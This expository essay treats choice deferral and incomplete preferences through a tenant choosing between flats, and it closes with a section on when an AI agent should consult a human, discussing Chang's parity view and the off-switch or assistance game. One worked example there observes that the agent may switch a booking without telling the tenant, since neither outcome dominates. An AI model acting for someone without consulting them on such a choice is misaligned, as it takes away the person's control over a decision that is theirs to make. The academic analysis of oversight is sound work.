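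To tell a gap from indifference between flats A and B, Eliaz and Ok's method needs a third option that affects the two flats differently. If A and B were the only flats, a tenant with a gap who took either would look exactly like an indifferent one. Eliaz and Ok therefore impose a condition on preferences called regularity. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that this condition adds no further restriction if the aim is only to account for choices, presumably because a theorist can reclassify any gap that choices don't reveal as indifference. Gerasimou's criterion doesn't need the condition, because a tenant with a gap would take neither flat even if A and B were the only ones.

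Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, shows that an agent who makes a series of swaps, each between options she is indifferent between, never ends up with something worse than she started with. Swaps across gaps can leave her worse off, as when the tenant goes from A+ to B and then from B to A. Mandler (2025), in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, restates the underlying definition, on which an agent is indifferent between two options if the same options are better than each and the same options are worse than each. The tenant is not indifferent between A and B on this definition, because A+ is better than A but not than B.

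Mandler also holds that one-shot choices cannot distinguish indifference from incompleteness. Gerasimou's criterion uses only one-shot choices, but it can distinguish them because his agent can respond to a gap by taking nothing, which an agent who must take something cannot do. The two criteria give the same result for the tenant, but they can conflict. If A and B were the only flats, Mandler would count her as indifferent because nothing would be better or worse than either, while Gerasimou would infer a gap if she took neither.

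So the observer needs to know how an agent responds to gaps before choosing a criterion. An agent who always defers when she has a gap shows no violation of WARP, so Eliaz and Ok's criterion can't detect her gaps. If she always takes something instead, she never defers, and Gerasimou's criterion implies that she has no gaps.

### Two other models of deferral

An empty C(M) is evidence of a preference gap only if the agent did not defer for some other reason. Gerasimou models two such reasons, and in both models the agent has complete preferences.

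In the undesirability model, which he calls desirability-constrained rationality, she defers because nothing is good enough. She ranks all the options and has a threshold x\*, which is the same for every menu and need not be available to her. If the best option in M is strictly better than x\*, C(M) contains the best options in M; otherwise C(M) = ∅. This is the value maximiser from the conflict experiments, with x\* as the outside option. The same idea appears in contract theory as the participation constraint, under which someone does not sign a contract that she expects to leave her no better off, even if no other is on offer.

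The model keeps WARP and Contraction Consistency and adds two axioms. Undesirability, the negation of Desirability, means that C({x}) = ∅ for at least one option x. Contractive Undesirability means that if C(M) = ∅ and N ⊂ M, then C(N) = ∅. Under this axiom, an agent who finds nothing good enough on a list won't find anything good enough on part of it either. Schelling violates this axiom because he would have bought either encyclopedia alone.

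An observer can recover the agent's ranking of the options above the threshold, but not of those at or below it, because she never chooses them. The threshold also has to be stable. Gerasimou cites research by Dhar and Sherman in which the same two products led people to defer when their bad features stood out but not when their good features did, which does not fit a fixed threshold x\*.

In the overload model, or overload-constrained rationality, the agent defers because the menu is too complex. Gerasimou introduces it with a letter to the *New York Times* from a man who, as a new shoe salesman, was told never to show a customer more than three pairs. A function ψ gives each menu a level of complexity, and the agent has a limit n. With u(x) for the value of x to her,

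- C(M) = ∅ if ψ(M) > n;
- otherwise, C(M) contains the options in M with the highest u(x).

A menu's complexity might be the number of options in it, or the seconds the chooser would need to go through them. Gerasimou assumes that a menu with one option is never too complex, that adding options never makes a menu less complex, and that if the chooser can handle the pairs {x, y} and {y, z}, she can also handle {x, z}.

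Desirability and WARP hold in this model too. Its two new axioms are Deferral Monotonicity and Binary Choice Consistency. Under Deferral Monotonicity, if the agent defers at a nonempty menu, she also defers at every menu that contains it. Binary Choice Consistency is transitivity for pairs: if x ∈ C({x, y}) and y ∈ C({y, z}), then x ∈ C({x, z}). An observer can recover only part of her preferences, because she may rank some pairs that she never faces in a menu simple enough for her to choose from.

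### Which observations tell the models apart

Gerasimou compares the three models axiom by axiom. A tick means every agent in the model satisfies the axiom, and a cross means some or all do not.

| Axiom | Incompleteness | Undesirability | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARP | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Binary Choice Consistency | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Contraction Consistency | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Strong Expansion | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
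| Desirability | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Undesirability | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Contractive Undesirability | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Deferral Monotonicity | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |

Undesirability is the easiest explanation to test. The observer offers the tenant each flat on its own. If she turns one down, that rules out both incompleteness and overload. If she would take every flat on its own but still defers when offered some longer list, the reason cannot be that no flat on the list was good enough.

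Distinguishing incompleteness from overload requires larger menus. One test is to add an option better than everything on a menu from which the agent defers. The tenant takes nothing from the menu of A and B, but takes D when it is added. This pattern violates Deferral Monotonicity, so the overload model cannot account for it. Her behaviour with A, A+ and B alone is compatible with the model, since it fits an agent who ranks all three flats but finds B too complicated to compare with either of the others.

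Merging menus can give the opposite result. Let A− be flat A again, at £1,220 a month. Suppose the tenant takes A+ from the menu of A+ and A, takes A from the menu of A and A−, but takes nothing when she sees all three. These choices violate Strong Expansion. A preference gap doesn't explain them, because she has shown that she prefers A+ to A and A to A−. But we would expect them from someone who can cope with only two options at a time.

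Some records fit both explanations. In Gerasimou's example there are four options, w, x, y and z. The agent takes any option offered alone, takes w from {w, x} and y from {y, z}, and defers at the other nine menus. Suppose w and x are A+ and A, and y and z are B+ and B, where B+ is flat B with £20 off the rent. The tenant takes the cheaper version when offered both versions of the same flat, and takes nothing when the menu includes both flats.

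On the incompleteness account, she prefers w to x and y to z and has gaps between all other pairs. On the overload account, she has a complete ranking with w above x and y above z, her limit is n = 1, and ψ is 1 for the six menus from which she takes something and 2 for the rest. If she is overloaded, making the comparison between A+ and B+ easier could help her, because she already ranks them. If she has a gap, a simpler presentation can't reveal a ranking, because she doesn't have one.

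Offering her flat D as well should decide between these accounts, but only if Deferral Monotonicity describes overload fairly well. Gerasimou accepts that it may not, since a clearly superior option might make a complicated menu easy to choose from. He defends the axiom by arguing that someone short of time may not find the superior option.

None of the three models can describe a shopper who refuses a product on its own but buys it when an inferior one is beside it, because all three satisfy Contraction Consistency. Dhar's results with inferior alternatives suggest that such shoppers exist. Gerasimou also lists causes of deferral that he does not model, including procrastination, search and inferences that people draw from the menu.

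How well incompleteness can be distinguished from overload depends heavily on the restrictions on ψ. If any menu could count as complex, an overload model could reproduce maximally dominant choice exactly by treating every menu without a dominant option as too complex and filling the gaps in the agent's preferences with any ranking that respects the preferences she already has. The tenant's choices and deferrals could then not show whether she ranks A and B but cannot work out how, or does not rank them.

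## The view that deferral keeps options open and avoids regret

In Gerasimou's one-period model, the tenant takes neither A nor B because neither flat is dominant. The model leaves out anything she might gain by waiting. Some economists suggest that she is waiting because she may be able to rank the flats next week, and signing a lease today would stop her acting on that ranking. Others suggest that she is protecting herself from regret, because she expects to blame herself for a bad flat but not for having no flat.

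### What waiting is worth

Suppose the tenant does not know how much a shorter commute matters to her. Both £5 and £12.50 a month for each minute saved seem reasonable. Flat A saves 40 minutes and costs £350 a month more than flat B. At the lower rate, the shorter commute is worth £200 a month, so B is better by £150. At the higher rate, it is worth £500, so A is better by £150.

She might learn which rate is right from a fortnight of trial commuting. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she has an even chance of choosing the wrong flat by signing today, at an average cost of £75 a month, or £900 over a year's lease. She should wait if both flats will still be available and a fortnight on her friend's sofa costs her less than £900.

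This reasoning does not require a preference gap. A tenant who gives each rate a probability of one half has complete preferences. She is indifferent between A and B, and £20 off the rent of A would make her prefer it. A tenant with a gap has no such probabilities and prefers one flat to another only if it is better at both rates. She does not prefer A+ to B, because B is still better by £130 at the lower rate. Both tenants have a reason to wait, because at either rate they would rather be able to choose between the flats than be tied to the wrong one.

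Economists call this a preference for flexibility, and David Kreps published the standard model of it in 1979. In his model, the agent first chooses a menu and later an option from it. Signing the lease for A amounts to choosing the menu {A}, and deferring amounts to keeping {A, B}. *Closure operators* (2022) explains the idea with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice knows that she ranks x above y and y above z, so to her the menu {x} is as good as {x, y, z}. Bob may turn out to rank y first, so a menu with both x and y is useful to him.

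In his doctoral thesis, *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (2005), Danan defines a person as indecisive between two options, and so as having a preference gap, if and only if she strictly prefers postponing the choice to committing now to either of them. He and Anthony Ziegelmeyer then recruited people for two laboratory sessions, so that they could postpone choosing between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. Committing at once earned a small bonus, which gave anyone who did not care about the timing a reason not to wait. Danan reports significant violations of completeness for both safer and riskier lotteries.

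### Leaving options open when in doubt

In *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017) studied an agent who follows a rule they call Cautious Deferral: "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." The agent has a complete preference relation that describes which menus she chooses, and a second one, which may have gaps, that describes which menus she is sure she prefers.

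Write M ⊵ N if she would choose menu M over menu N or is indifferent between them, and M ≽ N if she is sure that M is at least as good as N. The complete relation ⊵ agrees with ≽ wherever she is sure. One way to write the rule is then:

if M ≽ N does not hold, then M ∪ N ⊵ M.

The tenant is not sure that {A} is at least as good as {B}, or the reverse. By the rule, {A, B} ⊵ {A} and {A, B} ⊵ {B}. Since ⊵ is complete, it must also rank {A} against {B}, although she has no view on how they compare. If the two commuting rates get equal weight, {A} and {B} are tied, and {A, B} is worth £75 a month more than either. Someone who watched her choose between menus would see only a preference for longer menus and would not detect the gap.

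Pejsachowicz and Toussaert make two assumptions common in this literature. The first is independence: if the agent prefers M to N, she also prefers a lottery between M and some third menu to the same lottery with N in place of M. The second is continuity, which roughly means that a tiny change to a menu does not reverse a strict preference. Under these assumptions, even the smallest amount of indecisiveness implies a preference for flexibility everywhere. In symbols, M ∪ N ⊵ M for all menus M and N, including those she has no doubts about.

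This is surprising, because the rule seems to apply only when the agent is in doubt, and a tenant might be sure that she wants certain options off the list. Suppose there is a penthouse she can't really afford, and resisting it would be as unpleasant for her as losing £100 a month, whichever commuting rate is right. She then has no doubt that she prefers {A} to {A, penthouse}.

Suppose a coin toss now decides her menu. With the long version, she gets {A, penthouse} on heads and {A, B} on tails. With the short version, she gets {A} either way. The long version costs her £100 on heads. On tails, having B on the menu is worth £150 to her at the lower commuting rate and nothing at the higher one. On average, the long version is therefore £25 better than the short one at the lower rate and £50 worse at the higher rate, so she is in doubt and the rule requires her to keep the long version. But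 if ⊵ gives the rates equal weight, the long version is £12.50 worse and she chooses the short one.

She therefore can't both follow the rule and want to avoid the penthouse. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the same conflict arises with a biased coin or in a short version that offers only B. Independence matters because it extends her doubt about B to lotteries that also involve the penthouse.

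Pejsachowicz and Toussaert point out a tension with self-control. Many people find some choices hard and also keep temptations out of reach. If the theorem's assumptions hold for these people, they do not always keep their options open when in doubt.

### Deferring in one period and choosing in the next

Gerasimou adds time to his model more directly. The agent faces the same menus in two periods, and the choice correspondences C₁ and C₂ describe what she would take in each. Both satisfy the axioms of the one-period model, and two further axioms connect the periods:

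- Eventual Nonemptiness: C₂(M) ≠ ∅ for every nonempty menu M.
- Sequential Choice Consistency: if x ∈ C₁(M), then x ∈ C₂(M).

Under Eventual Nonemptiness, the decision-maker can't defer forever, as when someone must finally accept one of several job offers. Under Sequential Choice Consistency, she would still later take anything she would have taken at first.

Gerasimou proves that these conditions hold if and only if she takes the dominant options according to a preorder ≽₁ in the first period and according to a complete preorder ≽₂ in the second, where x ≽₂ y whenever x ≽₁ y. Eventual Nonemptiness makes ≽₂ complete, and Sequential Choice Consistency makes it preserve the earlier rankings. A strict preference can still become indifference. If the tenant would take only A+ from A and A+ on Monday, the axioms allow her to be willing to take either on Friday.

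The model does not describe what happens between the periods. For choices under uncertainty, Gerasimou fills this in with a theory by the economist Truman Bewley. The options are now acts, whose outcomes depend on which state of the world is the actual one. Instead of one probability distribution over the states, the agent has a set Π of distributions that she regards as admissible. In the version Gerasimou uses, an act f is at least as good as an act g if

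Σₛ π(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σₛ π(s)u(g(s)) for every π in Π,

where u(f(s)) is the utility of what f yields in state s.

Suppose the tenant has now settled on £10 a month for each minute of commuting. Counting rent and travel together, A costs her £1,300 a month and B costs £1,350. But the city may open an express line, which would cut the journey from B to 30 minutes and B's total cost to £1,150. She can't narrow the probability of the line further than 10% to 60%. At 10%, A is better by an average of £30 a month, and at 60%, B is better by an average of £70. She therefore has a preference gap, and taking £20 off the rent of A would not close it.

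In the first period she takes a flat only if it has the highest expected utility under every distribution in Π, so she takes neither A nor B. By the second period she has narrowed Π to a single distribution, and she maximises expected utility under it. If she settles on 40%, B is better by £30 and she takes it. Gerasimou notes that she could instead complete her preferences cautiously, by judging each flat at the admissible probability that is worst for it. She would then take A, since B at its worst costs her £1,330.

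Gerasimou's two axioms establish that the later preferences complete the earlier ones, but they do not produce these probabilities by themselves. Bewley's model is the special case in which the decision maker first requires every admissible distribution to agree and later relies on one of them.

### Bewley's inertia rule

Bewley proposed a different response to options that people cannot rank, known as inertia. As *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes it, the agent gives up a default option for an alternative if and only if she prefers the alternative. If the tenant already rents A and could move to B, she stays in A unless she prefers B, even if she does not think that A is at least as good as B.

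Inertia and maximally dominant choice give opposite results when the tenant is on her friend's sofa, can rent either A or B, and prefers each flat to the sofa. Under inertia, she keeps the sofa only if she prefers nothing to it, so she should move, although the rule does not settle which flat she takes. Under maximally dominant choice, she stays. Inertia can therefore explain why people keep an insurance policy they would not have chosen afresh, but not why Schelling went home without an encyclopedia.

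Inertia also does not depend on the gap closing. A tenant with a lease on A can keep it for years without finding out how A compares with B, and she has somewhere to live in the meantime.

### Regret about acting but not about holding back

*Choice Overload and Asymmetric Regret* (Buturak and Evren, 2016) explains deferral without preference gaps. The agent does not yet know her own tastes. She expects to regret taking an option if another available option turns out better, but she does not expect to regret taking nothing.

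Let u be one of the utility functions she may turn out to have, let E be the average over these functions, weighted by their probabilities, and let K ≥ 0 be the strength of her regret. The value of taking x from menu M is

E[u(x) − K(max u(y) − u(x))],

where the maximum is over all options y in M. Taking nothing has a fixed value a. The agent takes the option with the highest value if that is more than a, and nothing if it is less.

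Buturak and Evren give the example of a shopper who has never tried rose jam or hibiscus jam. She is equally likely to find that rose is worth 5 to her and hibiscus 1, or the reverse. Buying nothing is worth 0, and K, which multiplies her regret, is 2. If the shop sells only one of the jams, she can't regret her choice of jam, and buying it is worth 3 on average. If the shop sells both, she has an even chance of picking the worse one and feeling regret of 2 × (5 − 1) = 8, so her expected regret is 4. Buying either jam is then worth 3 − 4 = −1, so she buys nothing.

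Her decision to defer depends largely on her expecting to regret a wrong purchase but not to regret leaving empty-handed. If she expected to regret both, taking nothing would bring her 2 × 5 = 10 in regret, because one of the jams was certain to be worth 5. She would then buy. It isn't obvious that people exempt inaction from regret, since a tenant who loses both flats may well wish she had signed for one.

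Buturak and Evren show that an agent who feels no regret but expects to learn her tastes before a second period makes the same choices as one who anticipates regret. Let a be the value of going without until the second period, and K the weight of that period relative to the first. Committing now to x is worth (1 + K)E[u(x)], and waiting is worth a + K·E[max u(y)]. Comparing these two values gives the regret formula with one term moved to the other side. For the jams, committing is worth 3 × 3 = 9 and waiting is worth 0 + 2 × 5 = 10, so she again waits by a margin of 1.

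An experimenter can separate these two explanations by removing the second period. In Tversky and Shafir's pen experiment, the students could not come back for a pen later, and many still kept the cash. In one of the seven experiments in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones even though waiting gave them no more flexibility. In another, they did so even though waiting had no material benefit and cost them money. Keeping options open does not explain these results. Avoiding regret might, but so might a habit of treating important decisions as ones that need time.

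### Telling regret from incompleteness

The shopper who feels regret has a complete ranking of the jams. If a better rose jam were worth 0.2 more to her whatever her tastes, she would prefer it to hibiscus, but buying it from a shop that sold both would still be worth −0.6, so she would defer. Gerasimou's criterion would wrongly imply that she has a preference gap, because she never takes either jam when the other is available.

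An observer can tell the difference by making deferral worse. If buying nothing is worth −2 to the shopper instead of 0, her regret no longer outweighs the benefit of buying, and she buys a jam. An agent who follows maximally dominant choice still takes nothing, because her rule doesn't depend on how bad the outside option is. The same test works on the tenant if her friend asks for the sofa back.

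In another test, the shopper names a jam and the shopkeeper tosses a coin. On heads she gets the jam she named, and on tails she gets rose regardless. Her choice now affects what she gets only half the time, so her expected regret falls from 4 to 2. On the regret account, naming either jam is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so she accepts. If she instead has a gap between the jams and her preferences satisfy independence, she has the same gap between the two lotteries and still declines. Buturak and Evren also note that they need an independence axiom to obtain a complete ranking of the jams.

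Longer menus provide a third test. Suppose there are three jams and three equally likely tastes, each jam is worth 5 under a different taste and 1 under the other two, and K is 1. Buying from any pair of jams is then worth 1, but buying from all three is worth −⅓, because another available jam would be better under two of the tastes instead of one. Someone who buys from every pair but buys nothing when offered all three violates Strong Expansion, which does not fit maximally dominant choice, although overload could also explain it.

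Choices between menus can also help. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, observe that a person who fears regret may prefer {x} to {x, y} and {x, y} to {y}, because x is better on average and she is glad to have it available. Someone troubled by a gap between x and y, who does not expect it to close, prefers either option alone to having both. Only the first pattern is informative, because the shopper with two jams also prefers either jam alone and she has no gap.

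### If the gap does not close

Most of the case for delay depends on the agent knowing more or thinking more clearly later. If the tenant has only a probability q of learning from the trial fortnight which commuting rate is right, waiting is worth q × £900. If the fortnight costs her £200, she should wait only when q is above about 22%. At q = 0, she pays £200 to face the same two flats again, with no better reason to wait another fortnight than she had before.

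Arlegi and colleagues build Sen's distinction between tentative and assertive incompleteness into a model of menus. An agent who expects the gap between x and y to close prefers {x, y} to either {x} or {y}. If she expects the gap to remain, she prefers either single-option menu to {x, y}, because she foresees having to choose between things she can't rank. They mention the mother in *Sophie's Choice*, who must decide which of her two children will live and would surely rather not have had the choice. They think Pejsachowicz and Toussaert's result depends largely on the assumption that keeping more options open eventually removes the gap.

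*Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about an agent who is unsure of her preferences, does not expect to become surer before she has to choose, and dislikes being indecisive. She prefers menus with fewer undominated options. A tenant like this would be relieved to hear that someone else had rented flat B. She may still defer, but to avoid an unpleasant choice rather than because she expects to choose better later.

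If she saw no point in postponing and took the bonus, Danan's definition would not count her as having a preference gap. Gerasimou's two-period model would misdescribe the gap, because Eventual Nonemptiness requires her to take something in the second period whether or not she has made up her mind. If she still can't rank A and B and falls back on always taking the flat nearer her work, the model represents this rule as a completed preference.

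Little direct evidence exists on how often preference gaps close. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, had 308 people in Britain and Germany choose from the same 15 menus of money lotteries five times, without any feedback. Participants could avoid choosing, at a small expected cost. By the last round, 57.5% chose like utility maximisers with strict preferences, nearly twice as many as in the first round, but deferral stayed about as common. Most deferrals occurred on menus where the lotteries were complicated or none was clearly better.

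Repetition made people's choices more consistent without making them defer less. This is weak evidence that gaps persist, because deferral was rare from the start and some of it may have come from complexity. The participants also learned nothing new about the lotteries between rounds, whereas the tenant can try the train.

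## The view that an AI agent should hand incomparable options to a human

A tenant who postpones a decision expects to make it herself later. If an AI agent is looking for flats on her behalf, someone has to decide when it should consult her. For example, if the agent finds that she has a preference gap between flats A and B, it could sign for one of them anyway or ask her.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks an AI agent should hand incomparable options to a human, because some choices have no right answer until a person commits herself to one of the options. Computer scientists make a different argument using models called assistance games, in which a machine serves a person whose preferences only she knows. The machine should ask her because she can stop it from making a mistake. Unlike Chang's argument, this one depends on the machine's uncertainty rather than on preference gaps, so it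 applies just as well to people who have no gaps.

### What Chang means by a hard choice

In her 2024 chapter *Human in the Loop!*, Chang expects machines to make many of our choices for us. Some technologists would let machines inform human decisions but ban them from making decisions in our place. Chang doubts that anyone could enforce this ban worldwide, and points out that algorithms already choose the news people read and decide who gets a mortgage. So she looks for a way to make machines that choose for us safe and useful.

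One common answer is to keep a "human in the loop". This can mean that a person has to launch an autonomous weapon, can abort a machine's decision, or supplies the weights for its criteria. Chang proposes that the machine should recognise hard choices and bring in a human for them.

Chang defines a choice as hard if the options can be compared but neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Typically each is better in some respects. Her examples include choosing between becoming a physician and becoming an architect, but a hard choice need not be important. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she used the example of chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream.

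Someone who sees that two options are on a par has a preference gap between them. Chang uses "incomparable" only for options that cannot be compared at all, so she would not apply it to these. The small improvement test only rules out indifference, so it does not distinguish parity from incomparability.

The distinction matters to Chang because it affects whether one may toss a coin. She asks whether this is "intrinsically" permissible, meaning permissible because of how the options relate to each other rather than for some other reason, such as saving time. She thinks we may toss a coin if we are uncertain which option is better, as if we were choosing between two black boxes. We may also toss one if the options can't be compared, because they are then outside the scope of rational choice. But if they are on a par, tossing a coin is never intrinsically permissible. Her argument for involving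 a human therefore covers only some of the preference gaps that an AI agent might encounter.

She also has to show that hard choices are not just cases of ignorance. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out her argument with an example about dessert. Someone tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and cares only about which tastes better. Whipped cream would improve the pie, but might not make it tastier than the sorbet. By the small improvement test, the two are therefore not equally tasty, even though the taster knows exactly how both taste. An epistemicist could still reply that people can be unsure even about their own enjoyment, though the example makes that reply less plausible.

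Chang thinks such options are comparable because people sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one of them. She argues that those who regard the options as incomparable can't make sense of this. But people would also reach such conclusions if deliberation changed what they wanted.

### Why the human should commit

Chang bases her view of what people should do in hard choices on a distinction between two sources of reasons. Given reasons come from facts outside the agent's will, such as the length of a commute. Will-based reasons exist because the agent puts her will behind some feature of an option. Chang holds that when the given reasons leave two options on a par, a person can create a will-based reason by committing to one of them.

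Suppose the tenant commits to living close to her work. Flat A still saves her 40 minutes and costs £350 more than flat B. But on Chang's view, she now has most reason to take A, because she has made a short commute something she stands for. She could also take A without making such a commitment, which Chang calls drifting. Drifting is still an intentional choice, but it leaves the two flats on a par.

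Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang applied this to love. In her example, people who commit to Harry make him the best person for them to spend their lives with, while for those who drift into a relationship with him, he is only on a par with Tom or Dick. Chang accepted that machines can predict how someone would commit, but argued that human and machine values will diverge unless the person actually commits.

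This is the central step in her case against letting the agent decide. If an agent signs for flat A because the tenant would probably have committed to a short commute, it relies on a reason the tenant has not yet created. The tenant gets the flat she would have chosen, but without having made the commitment that would have made it the better one.

The Cherwell interviewer suggested that a machine that mishandled only hard choices would still decide most things well. Chang answered by comparing the machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Even if none of these choices is bad, a child who follows them all becomes the person her parents wanted and gives up part of her capacity to decide for herself.

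The comparison is persuasive for careers and marriages but less so for puddings. Even in serious matters, it does not show that the person has to commit before the choice is made. People commit themselves to families and home towns they never chose, and the tenant might commit herself to her short commute after the agent had signed the lease. To show that the commitment must come first, Chang would need to explain why a later one is worth less than one that settles the choice.

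### What Chang asks of designers

In her 2025 talk, Chang described how designers usually handle trade-offs. They may use a proxy, such as how closely an applicant's CV resembles those of successful employees. Or they may give each criterion a weight and adjust the weights until the results seem acceptable. A machine built either way can return only three results when it compares A with B, namely that A is better, that B is better or that they are equal.

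Chang wants machines to be able to return a fourth result, that the options are on a par, and then to stop. In a sentence Wang quotes from her chapter, she writes that in hard choices a machine should "halt its processing and await human input".

*The Parity Model*, an undated Oxford Faculty of Law page about her research project, describes how this might work in recruitment. The designers program the system with criteria for judging applicants. When two applicants present a hard choice, the system flags it for the hiring committee, whose members clarify which values matter most to them. Their answer settles the case and changes the algorithm. The team is also building a prototype app, based on a large language model, that would take people through the values at stake in their own hard choices and ask them for possible commitments. The project was planned to last one year and use simplified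 "toy" models.

Feeding the committee's answers back into the algorithm would save the members from having to settle the same trade-off repeatedly. If they commit to valuing experience over qualifications, the system can rank many later applicants by itself. But it may then apply that commitment to applicants the members did not have in mind when they made it.

Chang told Cherwell that the change would be expensive and require fundamentally rewiring AI models, and that alignment, the task of making AI systems act according to human values, is impossible without it. To explain why, she imagined models that could not treat two options as equal and always ranked one above the other. She said designers would obviously correct such models, so they should also allow for options that are on a par.

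This supports adding a fourth result, but it supports less strongly the claim that alignment depends on it. When two options are equally good, a model that wrongly ranks one higher still chooses an option as good as the other. A false ranking of options on a par does harm only if it matters who makes the choice and how, so the claim about alignment still depends on Chang's argument about commitment.

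### Goodman's argument that AI cannot resolve hard choices

Goodman uses Chang's theory to argue that AI systems, however intelligent they become, should not be expected to resolve hard choices between options on a par. Designers train a machine-learning system with an objective function, which reduces everything good or bad about a result to a single number. One number is always greater than, less than or equal to another. Options on a par stand in none of these relations, so Goodman concludes that no objective function can represent them.

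Goodman extends the argument to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people value by observing what they choose. He objects that people's values depend partly on will-based reasons, which outward behaviour does not reveal. On his view, a person's preferences may not be settled until she chooses, so an observer may have nothing to discover beforehand.

Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to be fair to men and women. He cites a survey that found more than 21 definitions of algorithmic fairness. One requires that suitable men and suitable women have the same chance of being recommended, while another requires the same chance for men and women in general. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that several such conditions can't usually be satisfied together, even approximately. Goodman infers that some definitions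 are on a par, that only people can commit to one of them, and that handing this decision to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable".

Kleinberg and colleagues' proof shows that designers must give something up, as the tenant must if no flat is both the nearest and the cheapest. One compromise could still be the best, so the proof does not establish that the definitions are on a par. Goodman therefore relies on a further premise, that fairness is an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people can dispute its use with good arguments on each side and no way to settle the matter.

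His point about single numbers also has a limit, because designers can train a system to estimate several utility functions for the same person and to rank two options only when those functions agree. They still use a single number to measure how well the system fits its data, but that number does not rank the options. Such a system would not resolve a hard choice in Goodman's sense, since it would not create a reason, but it might be able to hand the choice to a human.

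Goodman himself seems to be pursuing something like this. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's page, he is Chief Innovation Officer at the US Department of Defense and is leading an early-stage project with Chang, Russell and others. They want to build personalised algorithms that recognise when senior military commanders face hard choices and help them work through those choices.

### The assistance game

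Russell's proposal is also the basis of the assistance game. In this game, the machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences. It is uncertain at first what these are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a simple version in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon revisit and extend it in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025).

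The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot has a proposal, and there is a default that stays in place unless someone changes it. The robot can do one of three things:

- act, which means carrying out the proposal at once;
- do nothing, which leaves the default in place;
- defer, which means letting the human either approve the proposal or switch the robot off and keep the default.

Suppose the tenant has provisionally booked flat B, and her AI agent could switch the booking to flat A. This time she has no preference gap and knows exactly how much a minute off her commute is worth to her. The agent knows only that the figure is equally likely to be £5 or £12.50 a month. As before, A is worse than B by £150 a month at the lower figure and better by £150 a month at the higher one.

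If the agent switches the booking, the average gain is zero. If it does nothing, the gain is also zero. If it asks her, she approves the switch only when A is better, so the average gain is £75. In general, let u be the value of the proposal to the human minus the value of the default. Then

- acting is worth E[u];
- doing nothing is worth 0;
- deferring is worth E[max(u, 0)].

Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, deferring to a human who makes no mistakes is never worse than acting or doing nothing. If the robot thinks u could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better. The tenant's fortnight of trial commuting was valuable for the same reason, except that she had to find out the rate herself, while the agent can benefit from it by asking.

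The case for deferring is weaker when humans make mistakes. If the tenant gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking her is worth £75 − £150e, which is still positive as long as she is right more than half the time. But if the agent already knows that the higher rate is correct, acting is worth £150 and deferring is worth only £150(1 − e), because she might wrongly reject it. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, mistakes are also more common when the two options are close in value.

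If asking also costs the tenant £10, for example in lost time, an agent that already knows her preferences never asks, even if she never makes mistakes. An agent that is uncertain about the rate still asks if her answers are reliable enough. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to supervise a robot should not penalise it for asking questions.

They also conclude that designers should not build robots that keep only a single best estimate of what a person wants. In their 1,000 simulations of a robot learning from 30 noisy choices, the robots with a single best estimate never deferred.

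### A human with several utilities

So far the human has had one utility function and therefore complete preferences. Benavoli and colleagues then consider a human with several utility functions, partly because people forced to choose between incomparable options may answer inconsistently, which a robot could mistake for error. Each outcome then has a vector of payoffs, one for each utility function. For the tenant, (3, 1) could mean 3 for a short commute and 1 for a low rent.

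One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every utility and better on at least one. If neither outcome dominates and their payoffs differ, the human has a preference gap between them. Benavoli and colleagues assume that if the robot defers, the human approves its proposal only when the proposal dominates the default. Otherwise she keeps the default, much as she would under Bewley's inertia rule.

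Their Proposition 5 has four cases, depending on whether the human makes mistakes and whether the robot is uncertain about her utilities. The table compares these cases with the results for a single utility.

| Human | Robot | Deferring, one utility | Deferring, several utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes no mistakes | certain | as good as the better alternative | never dominated |
| makes mistakes | certain | never best | always dominated |
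| makes no mistakes | uncertain | always best | never dominated |
| makes mistakes | uncertain | depends on the case | depends on the case |

Benavoli and colleagues describe the two sets of results as essentially equivalent, but the results differ in an important way when the human makes no mistakes and the robot is uncertain. Deferring is then always best with one utility, but with several it is only guaranteed not to be dominated. As with flats A and B, an undominated option need not be at least as good as the alternatives.

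Suppose flat A gives the tenant (3, 1) and flat B, the default, gives her (1, 3). The agent knows this, and she makes no mistakes. If the agent defers, she sees that A does not dominate B and keeps B, which yields (1, 3). If the agent switches the booking to A, the result is (3, 1). Neither result dominates the other, so the agent may either defer or switch without telling her. Doing nothing would also yield (1, 3), so the payoffs give the agent no reason to ask her.

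Now suppose the default is (0, 0) and the agent has found a flat that is equally likely to give her (3, 3) or (−1, −1). She would recognise which it is. If the agent acts, she gets (1, 1) on average. If the agent defers, she takes the flat when it is worth (3, 3) and keeps the default when it is not, for an average of (1.5, 1.5). Deferring now dominates both acting and doing nothing.

However, this tenant has no preference gap. The flat is either better than the default on both counts or worse on both, and the result would be the same if we gave her a single utility of 3 or −1. The agent should defer because it is uncertain about something she knows.

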